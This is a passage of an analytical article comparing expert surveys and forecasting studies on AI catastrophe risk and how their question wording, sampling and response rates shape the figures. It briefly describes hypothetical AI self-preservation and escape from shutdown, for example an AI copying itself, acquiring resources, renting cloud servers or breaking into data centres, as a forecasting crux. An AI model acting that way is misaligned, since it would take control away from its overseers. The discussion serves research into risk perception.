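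The 3% also depends on how the coders sorted the answers. They put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but a worry about trusting AI with high-stakes decisions "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" under alignment and control, and "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" under safety. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match or beat people at most tasks.) Karanam says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group was worried about controlling advanced AI.

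It is hard to say how large a category combining existential risk with alignment and control would be, because one answer could go into several categories and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. If no answer was in both, the combined share would be 7.4%, just ahead of jobs. If every existential-risk answer was also in alignment and control, it would be 4.0%. Combining the last five categories in the table gives a range of 4% to 12%.

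Merging categories makes any concern look bigger. O'Donovan and colleagues merge malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use, and get nearly 25%. Some in that group might have catastrophe in mind, since a fear that terrorists would use AI to design a virus would presumably count as malicious use. Others plainly don't, such as the respondent quoted as the example of malicious use, who begins by ruling out any worry about a rogue superintelligence. On any reasonable grouping, most researchers in 2024 named something other than losing control of AI.

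### Benefits and risks

The survey also asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 87% thought the benefits outweighed or balanced the risks and 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics, the corresponding figures were 57% and 28%.

The 87% combines two different answers, which Tech Brew reports separately: 54% of researchers saw more benefits than risks, and 33% thought the two were about equal. It would be just as accurate to report that 42% thought the risks were at least as great as the benefits. People who judge AI favourably overall may still worry about catastrophe, as many optimists in the AI Impacts survey did.

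### How one researcher can fit both results

The two surveys ask different questions, so a researcher can answer both honestly without contradicting herself. She might think that AI-written falsehoods are already damaging elections, and also put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%. If the UCL team asked for her one main worry, she would write "fake news", which the coder would file under misinformation, so she would count toward the 8.8% and not the 3.4%. If AI Impacts asked her for a probability, she would answer 5%, which is the median.

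If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance but worried more about something else, nobody would choose extinction as their main worry in the UCL survey, while the median answer to the AI Impacts question would be 5%. If instead 3.4% of researchers worried most about extinction and the rest gave it no chance, the UCL figure would be 3.4% and the AI Impacts median would be zero. So a low count of researchers who worry most about extinction can't refute either median.

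Besides its open question, the UCL survey had a list of possible harms on which people could tick as many as they liked. Tech Brew reports that 77% ticked misinformation. Only 8.8% of answers to the open question mentioned it, so around two-thirds of respondents thought misinformation was a harm but wrote about something else when they had to pick one. The open question could also miss most of the people who worry about existential risk. The AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers have both worries, since false information topped its list of harms and the median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was still 5%.

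In the AI Impacts survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. In the UCL survey, 3% to 4% named existential risk. If the two samples held the same views, more than 90% of the people who gave catastrophe at least a 5% chance would have thought first of something else.

That is possible, but it raises a question about how seriously they meant the 5%. Gowers multiplies the probability by the number of lives lost, so a 5% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 400 million lives. Someone who believed the 5% figure and reasoned this way would be unlikely to put fake news first. One explanation is that people don't decide what to worry about by multiplying. Homeowners asked what worries them about their house will often mention the roof or the mortgage, and most of them still insure it against fire. People also tend to worry about things that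 are happening now, or that they can do something about.

Another explanation is that many respondents had no probability in mind until they were asked for one in a survey. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that researchers will supply a number if asked, but that it isn't really "their" probability of catastrophe. Dietterich, who refused to take part in the AI Impacts survey, similarly doubted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that most respondents do any careful risk analysis. The UCL result doesn't prove them right, but it is roughly what one would expect if they were. It also supports reading the 5% loosely, as "a real possibility".

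### Should surveys ask for probabilities at all?

O'Donovan and colleagues think the AI Impacts survey asked the wrong kind of question. They object that its designers treated researchers as having privileged knowledge of the future, and asked them for numerical estimates about an event the designers had chosen. A respondent who can only give a number can't reply that the event is badly defined, or that the real danger is something else. They think such surveys hide the diversity and uncertainty that are normal in science.

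AI Impacts mentioned extinction to every respondent, so its results don't show how many would have brought it up themselves. The wording of its questions also affected the probabilities people gave. The UCL question is much better for finding out what researchers would talk about unprompted.

But asking for one worry also shapes the answers, because it allows each person a single priority and discards the rest, however strongly held. It also doesn't capture uncertainty, which a probability can at least express. O'Donovan and colleagues say their results support an idea from the sociology of technology, that the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed. Their evidence is that researchers gave many different answers. This shows that researchers differ from one another, but not that any of them is unsure, since someone completely certain that bias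 is AI's worst problem and someone who only suspects it would both have written "bias".

The UCL team also concludes that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and not as a potential superintelligence. The list of worries fits that description fairly well. Another result fits it less well: 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had different things in mind. Among those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. For hype, the figures were 2% and 10% respectively.

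Surveys in other formats gave different results. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts could each choose three top concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, well over twice the share of any worry in the UCL table, partly because everyone had three choices and a shorter list. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth among top concerns but twentieth for severity, although experts rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. In the survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 78% of 111 experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but agreeing with a statement takes much less conviction than naming a risk unprompted.

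The right figure for an event organizer depends on the event's subject. If the question is "What should worry us most about AI?", proportional balance based on the UCL answers would give existential risk about one seat in thirty, or one in fourteen on the most generous count that includes alignment. If the question is "Could AI cause a catastrophe?", the UCL figure is the wrong one, because it doesn't show how the other 97% would answer. The AI Impacts distribution shows the range of views on that question, for 2023 and among the people who replied.

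### Three other ways of asking

In March and April 2022, before the launch of ChatGPT, Bao asked 2,352 US-based researchers who had written AI papers to rate how likely AI was to have each of ten effects, five good and five bad. Bao then used latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, which Bao calls ambivalent, made up 41% of those in the analysis and expected both large benefits and serious harms. Another 23% were supportive, expecting large benefits and little harm, and 21% were "skeptical", meaning skeptical of AI rather than of warnings about it. The remaining 15% held weaker views.

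The sizes of these groups can depend heavily on how the analyst defines them. Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a new version of the analysis in 2025, based on the same survey of 2,352 people. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, the ambivalent group is again 41%, but the skeptical group has shrunk to 9.5%, and a group with middling views on both benefits and harms has grown from 9% to 28.8%. A debate between an optimist and a pessimist would leave out the ambivalent group. Bao's five harms included inequality, lost jobs and threats to personal liberty, but not extinction, so the study did not measure how many respondents feared something worse.

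The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed its own community for a report on the future of the field. Its president, Francesca Rossi, selected 24 experienced researchers, including Dietterich, to write the report. The survey received 475 responses, about a fifth of them from students and 53% from North America (AAAI, 2025). Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only a little over 55% chose reasoning. The percentages for each topic therefore reflect the views of people who were interested enough to select it.

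O'Donovan and colleagues pick out two of the AAAI results. In the first, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They answered no later than early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to what they would say after the progress since then. The question was also about methods, and a researcher could expect current approaches to fail but still fear AGI produced by another approach. In the second, 77% gave priority to AI with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over the direct pursuit of AGI. Few people would want an unacceptable profile, so the 23% who chose AGI may be the more surprising result.

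Pew Research Center (2025) put the same questions to US adults and to AI experts, who numbered 1,013 according to O'Donovan and colleagues. The two groups differed widely on some subjects. eWeek reports that 73% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people work, compared with 23% of the public. On regulation they largely agreed. Both groups were more worried that government would be too lax than too strict, and 57% of experts and 55% of the public wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Many of the experts who were optimistic about AI at work must also have wanted tighter rules, or at least more control over AI in their own lives, and a programme that booked them only to defend AI would leave out those views.

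## Surveys of people who work on AI risk

Most of the researchers who answered the AI Impacts and University College London surveys build or use AI, and few study catastrophe professionally. Those who do give much higher estimates. In February 2026, people due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting on existential risk, answered a survey asking for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers a similar question about the next 100 years in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%.

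Some of the gap may come from the question, which didn't mention AI. One attendee wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One attendee put extinction itself below 10% but gave permanent disempowerment a significant chance, and added that such a future might not be bad. Another did not count any future in which human preferences still had a major influence. But the two surveys probably differ most in who answered them.

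### Who was at the summit

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the summit, published answers from the 59 attendees who agreed to share them. It did not give a response rate or say how it chose the guests. *Summit on Existential Security 2023* describes how CEA chose guests for an earlier meeting, which it expected about 160 people to attend. A committee of eight advisers picked some people for their work and for how much they could help other attendees. CEA also asked about 25 people to recommend contacts who were less well known to the rest of the community. Recommendations like these bring in new people, but rarely those who think the recommender's work is pointless.

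One reader of the 2026 results complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain ideas, told them to read memos by the most central figures in that group, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. This critic guessed that the guests represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that this selection was fair for an event about existential risk, and that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Another reader listed five camps within the field and suggested asking whether the organisers had invited each camp's biggest critics of the consensus. An attendee thought that about half of the five camps were decently represented. Another commenter pointed out that people who worry about AI's present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a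 summit on "existential security".

The complaint about the memos matters less for the P(doom) results, because a few memos are unlikely to have changed anyone's estimate very much. But 43 of the 59 wanted more resources to go towards preventing people from seizing power with AI's help, and several of the most widely read memos recommended this.

The survey is a good guide to how much concerned experts disagree, but it can't show what experts in general believe. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. The lowest answer equalled the median among AI researchers, and nine people answered 70% or more. Forecasts of when AI will be able to do nearly all jobs explain only about 6% of the variation. People who expected this sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25.

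The attendees' priorities might also surprise someone booking a "concerned" speaker. On average, they leaned slightly against devoting more resources to the danger of AI itself taking over, although those who expected such AI by 2032 leaned the other way. Only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to name up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy ranked much higher.

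### A panel of risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports a Delphi study of 272 specialists. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The method is meant to clear up disagreements that come from misread definitions and to stop people from deferring to the most senior person present. The specialists gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and again in November, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with anonymous comments, and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 specialists, 214 completed all three rounds.

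For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming governments and companies carried on as they were, three risks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5: dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, and weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. These five scores are within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means very little. The estimated chances of catastrophic harm differ more clearly, from 21.5% for dangerous capabilities to 12.8% for false information. Experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe to 18 of the 24 risks, and five stayed above 10% even if society took practical, affordable precautions.

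In those figures, "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that cost $150 billion and killed nobody would qualify. An expert could put the chance of such a catastrophe at 20% and the chance of extinction at a tiny fraction of 1%.

The team recruited people by email, through other participants, through professional networks, and with a public form on which experts could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations were tracked, 163 (20%) completed the survey. As many as 109 of the 272 respondents may therefore have come through routes with no known response rate. To qualify, people needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. These criteria exclude researchers from other fields, such as computer vision, who looked into AI risk briefly, dismissed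 it and returned to their earlier work.

The team warns that experts who nominate themselves for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general. It adds that people rated only the risks they specialised in, where their concern may be especially high. Repeated rounds don't correct for this, because panel members can learn only from each other. Some skeptics did take part, including one who commented that today's AI tools are not advanced enough to form goals of their own.

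The ranking is safer to use than the probabilities, because a bias that raised every score equally would not change the order. But each risk had its own set of raters, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain, and some groups may be more prone to worry than others.

### Field's two clusters

Severin Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), covered safety researchers and a larger number of other AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from that fellowship. Their group's average scores are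 all multiples of one-seventh, so there appear to have been only seven safety researchers in the sample.

Field asked people how much they agreed with nine statements, and looked for answers that tended to occur together. Despite its title, the paper reports no probabilities of doom. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, and that we can always switch off an AI that behaves badly. This is the "controllable tool" worldview. In the "uncontrollable agent" worldview, people who believed that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to believe that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

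The two worldviews are clusters of beliefs, though, and many people hold some beliefs from each. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, while 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. An organiser who sorted experts into two groups by worldview could not place these people clearly in either.

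Field also measured how well the experts knew AI safety vocabulary. One term was "instrumental convergence", the basic AI safety concept that intelligent agents will pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little about it.

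### Do skeptics worry less because they know less?

The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with these terms, so Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, the remedy is better teaching, and a panel organiser might reasonably prefer speakers who know the research.

But the link is weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some other comparisons look stronger, but the one for "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) rests on only about 25 people who knew the term. Of those, 15%, or about four people, thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else.

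Even a strong correlation wouldn't show whether unfamiliarity causes low concern or low concern discourages people from reading about the subject. Career choice could also produce the pattern, since a safety fellowship attracts worried people and then teaches them the vocabulary.

In an experiment that bears on this, Field had respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and then rate the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly overall, but not by enough to show that the readings had any effect. If unfamiliarity with the arguments were the main reason for low concern, one would expect the warnings to have raised it more. But the texts took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per text, so the experiment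 could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Other surveys offer little support for the theory. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, even respondents who had given the subject little thought gave a median estimate of 5%, which is far from dismissing the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found no significant correlation between how much attendees at a Harvard talk in March 2026 already knew about the arguments and how high they put the risk on arrival. The attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so the result may not hold for other people.

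A skeptic could also use the argument from ignorance to conclude that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. The safety researchers in Field's survey knew less than the other respondents about some standard machine-learning techniques. A vocabulary test can also miss people who hold an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents agreed that advanced AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means, although most of them barely knew the term. Some skeptics surely haven't met the best arguments for concern, but Field's results are not a good reason to assume that of any particular skeptic.

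### Asking the people who didn't answer

Some skeptics who know the field well reject the questions that surveys ask. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been criticising AI research since at least 1972. When he received a questionnaire about the future of AI, he wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote that reply with his permission. They had sent the questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013. One question closely resembles the five-way question that AI Impacts later used, but respondents had to assume only that machines will one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The worst outcome listed was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

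| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean for "existential catastrophe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |

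All four groups answered the same question at about the same time, yet the highest group mean was four times the lowest. The overall mean also depended on response rates. People from the two general-intelligence conferences made up a fifth of those invited but over two-fifths of those who replied, partly because Müller and Bostrom had organised one conference and hosted the other. The overall mean was 18%, but it would be about 12% if each group counted in proportion to the number of people invited from it.

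Müller and Bostrom worried that people like Dreyfus were missing from their results, so they tried to find out what the non-respondents thought. They picked 28 of them at random (11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors) and urged them by personal email to answer. Of the three who did, the two from the most-cited group expected human-level AI sooner than the rest of that group had, and the one from the philosophy conference expected it earlier than the conference group's mean but later than its median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the fear that non-respondents expected AI to take longer, but added that the sample was too small for a confident judgment.

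They were right to be cautious. If half of all non-respondents thought the whole subject misguided, three picked at random would still all come from the other half one time in eight. These three were not a random sample either, because 25 of the 28 went on refusing, probably including the people most hostile to the questionnaire. The check also compared only dates, so it gives no information about how dangerous non-respondents thought AI would be. The idea is still good. A survey team that paid a small random sample of non-respondents enough to get most of them to answer would learn more about bias than it could from thousands of extra volunteers.

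### Comparing the groups

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers a panel of forecasters, including AI experts. Also in 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) surveyed people who work in US national security. In IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 72% ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among the top three threats. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the highest level they would accept to keep America's lead in AI. That 61% could include both someone who would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and someone who would accept 40%, so it isn't an estimate of risk.

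| Who answered, and when | What they estimated | Median, unless marked | Comparable with the first row? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, autumn 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | – |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% | Roughly |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 (Kestin and Soares) | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% bracket before the talk, 60–80% after | Loosely: added assumption, no deadline |
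| Experts in a forecasting tournament, published 2023 | AI causes extinction this century | About 3% | Loosely: leaves out disempowerment |
| Four groups, 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | Long-run outcome of human-level AI is an existential catastrophe | 18% (mean) | No, but close to the AI Impacts five-way question, which had a mean of 9% in 2023 |
| Risk specialists, September–November 2025 (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*) | A given risk causes, for example, over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses by 2030 | 12.8% to 21.5% for the five most severe risks (means) | No: much smaller harm |
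| Experts on a forecasting panel, May–June 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050 | 62% | No: far smaller harm |
| National security practitioners, April–July 2026 (IST) | Whether the risk of catastrophe reaches their own limit | 61% said it did | No: not a probability |

The fairest comparison is between the summit attendees and the AI researchers, though they were surveyed more than two years apart, during rapid progress, and the summit question covered every cause and had an earlier deadline. Nobody has asked both groups both questions, so how much each difference contributes to the gap is unknown. But Müller and Bostrom found a fourfold difference from the choice of group alone, so a fivefold difference between researchers and summit attendees is unsurprising.

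## Forecasting projects that bring concerned and skeptical experts together

Most surveys of AI researchers and risk specialists question people separately, so respondents don't have to hear the other side's reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, has run three projects that put the same questions to concerned and skeptical people. In two of them, the participants also argued with each other. Many of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead, mostly in geopolitics. Most earned the title, which requires no knowledge of AI, by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

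### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and ended shortly before the launch of ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The 172 questions ranged from AI test scores a couple of years ahead to human extinction by 2100. Participants first forecast alone, then in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and later in mixed teams. They wrote down their reasons and commented on each other's.

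A prize for the best forecast of the year 2100 would come too late to motivate anyone. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute instead paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, which gave everyone a motive to understand the other side. Those who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of extinction from every source. Their accuracy suggests that they understood the other participants, but it is only weak evidence that the risks are low. The people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was, despite the bonuses for accuracy.

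| Median probability that AI causes human extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times theirs for 2030. Measured in percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. But opinion varied far more within each group than between them. Even excluding people who answered zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. Most of the AI experts' estimates fell between one in a thousand and near certainty. An organiser who invited one superforecaster as the skeptic and one AI expert as the concerned voice could easily end up with a superforecaster who was more worried than the expert.

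People who estimated a high risk from AI also tended to estimate high risks from pandemics and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore be a more general disagreement about how easily civilisation could end, which evidence about AI would not settle.

The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and concern about AI is common in it. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who stayed were probably open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could end the world. The organisers warned that those who signed up were not representative of experts in their fields. Still, the AI experts' 3% is no higher than the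 5% that AI Impacts found among AI researchers, though the 5% also covers permanent disempowerment.

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Several blamed the format. One, working with a dozen mostly anonymous teammates, spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and then often waited more than a week for feedback, by which time the details were no longer fresh. Another had often changed their mind in conversation but couldn't remember ever doing so in a comment thread, and wanted live calls.

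### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, such as a flipped coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked for the risk of extinction as "1 in X". The new median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%. For extinction caused by AI, the median fell to 1 in 30 million.

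One explanation is that people overstate small risks when they give them as percentages, because they mostly use percentages for things like elections, where the answer lies between 5% and 95%. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement observed that 0.1% sounds low, while the equivalent "1 in 1,000" sounds high. On this view, the public never believed that extinction had a one in twenty chance, and expert medians may be inflated in the same way.

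Another commenter replied that the examples could have caused the difference. Someone who has just read about very rare events, such as a lightning strike or a newborn growing up to be president, may pick a similarly low number. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time. A better test would have one group answer in percentages after reading about the rare events, and another answer in "1 in X" form after reading about dice and fatal car accidents.

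Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is a very reliable summary of what the public believes, because people whose answers can move that far probably had no number in mind. Nobody ran the comparison on experts, so the effect on them is harder to judge. One of the institute's employees expected it to be smaller, since most of the experts had already thought about the risks and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter who had blamed percentages replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. For example, a thousandfold drop would turn the AI experts' 3% into about 1 in 33,000.

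The tournament answers give some reason to expect less than that. The AI experts' median for 2030 was 0.02%, so they were willing to enter small fractions of a percent. If they had thought the risk of extinction by 2100 was one in a million, they could have entered that too.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the institute tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields) and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the equal numbers don't measure how common each view is.

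For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the institute defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A collapse counted only if the human population stayed below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The definition left out futures in which billions of people live under the control of machines. One reader of the results thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and so would have looked more skeptical on this question than on a broader one.

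| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap narrowed by about five points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. It is unclear whether the skeptics' arguments caused this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

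Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap. This is a better test than Field's vocabulary questions of the theory that skeptics haven't learned the case for concern. These skeptics spent a median of 80 hours learning it, and their final estimate of the risk was about one in 800. However, there were only 11 of them, and the institute had chosen them for their low estimates.

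The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's minds about 2100. A good crux is hard to find, for a reason that a small invented example makes clear. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives some event a 50% chance of happening by 2030, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 35% if it happens and 15% if it doesn't. The average is 25%, which is that person's estimate today. A skeptic gives the event a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 1% if it happens and at zero if it doesn't, so the skeptic's estimate today is 0.1%. The two are now 24.9 points apart. They will be 34 points apart if the event happens and 15 if it doesn't. If we take 30% as the chance of the event, midway between their two probabilities, the expected gap is

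0.3 × 34 + 0.7 × 15 = 20.7 points.

Resolving the question would close about a sixth of the gap on average, but only because the two people disagree about how likely the event is. If they gave it the same probability, the possible widening and narrowing of the gap would cancel out exactly. So if two camps expect much the same from the next few years, the events of those years can't be expected to bring their views together.

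One of the best cruxes the institute found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, the answer should narrow the gap from 22.7 points to 21.5, about 5%. The question was still open to interpretation. One reader noted that an AI might avoid shutdown by renting computers from several cloud companies, or by breaking into secure data centres, which is far harder. Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds.

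The two sides disagreed mostly about what happens after 2030. They differed on how long AI will take to far exceed human abilities, how often such systems will develop goals that lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The skeptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the record of intelligent species, noting that on most continents many large animals went extinct after humans arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics considered a poor guide to the future.

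The two groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years. The median probability that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population, or push average well-being below 4 out of 10 was 30% among the skeptics and 40% in the concerned group. This question had a longer deadline and a wider range of bad outcomes, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to the agreement. The skeptics mainly doubted that AI would destroy humanity within 77 years, and most of them were not confident that it would turn out well.

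Several skeptics also objected to the idea that their low estimates meant they were relaxed about the risk. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If a moderator asked these panellists only for their P(doom), they would sound further apart on policy than they were.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

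The institute's current project is much larger and doesn't ask participants to persuade each other. Since June 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, has asked the same people new questions about once a month, and it will continue until 2028. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that 339 experts took part in the first three rounds: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public.

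The policy group includes people from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, and from AI Now, which is better known for criticising the power of technology companies. Arvind Narayanan, who with Kapoor described AI as "normal technology", co-wrote the white paper. This is a wider range of opinion than either the summit or the persuasion tournament attracted.

The team wanted to recruit the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. It drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, researchers who wrote top-rated conference papers, leading economists, contributors to major AI models, and research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy. It also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and 172 people other invitees had recommended. It pays experts $2,000 for a full year and gives prizes for accuracy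 and well-explained reasons. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

The four main lists contained about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one survey. The share was 11% for policy specialists and under 4% for people in industry. Murphy and colleagues compared respondents with the people they had originally set out to invite. Among respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, twice the share among intended invitees, and only 8% worked at a leading AI company, compared with 18% of intended invitees. The team weights responses to correct for such differences and reports that this barely changes the results. But weighting works only for traits the team has measured, and those do not include whether someone thinks the whole subject is silly.

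An expert's field was a weak predictor of their forecasts about the pace of AI. In the first three rounds, the team compared the four professions with each other on every question about the pace of AI, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. Inviting one economist and one computer scientist therefore doesn't guarantee a range of views on how fast AI will progress.

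In the panel's ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about catastrophe, which it defined as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Today that would be over 800 million people. The institute asked panelists for separate estimates depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

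| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists both explained the difference by saying that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt effective protections before one killed a tenth of humanity. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% of the risk to AI.

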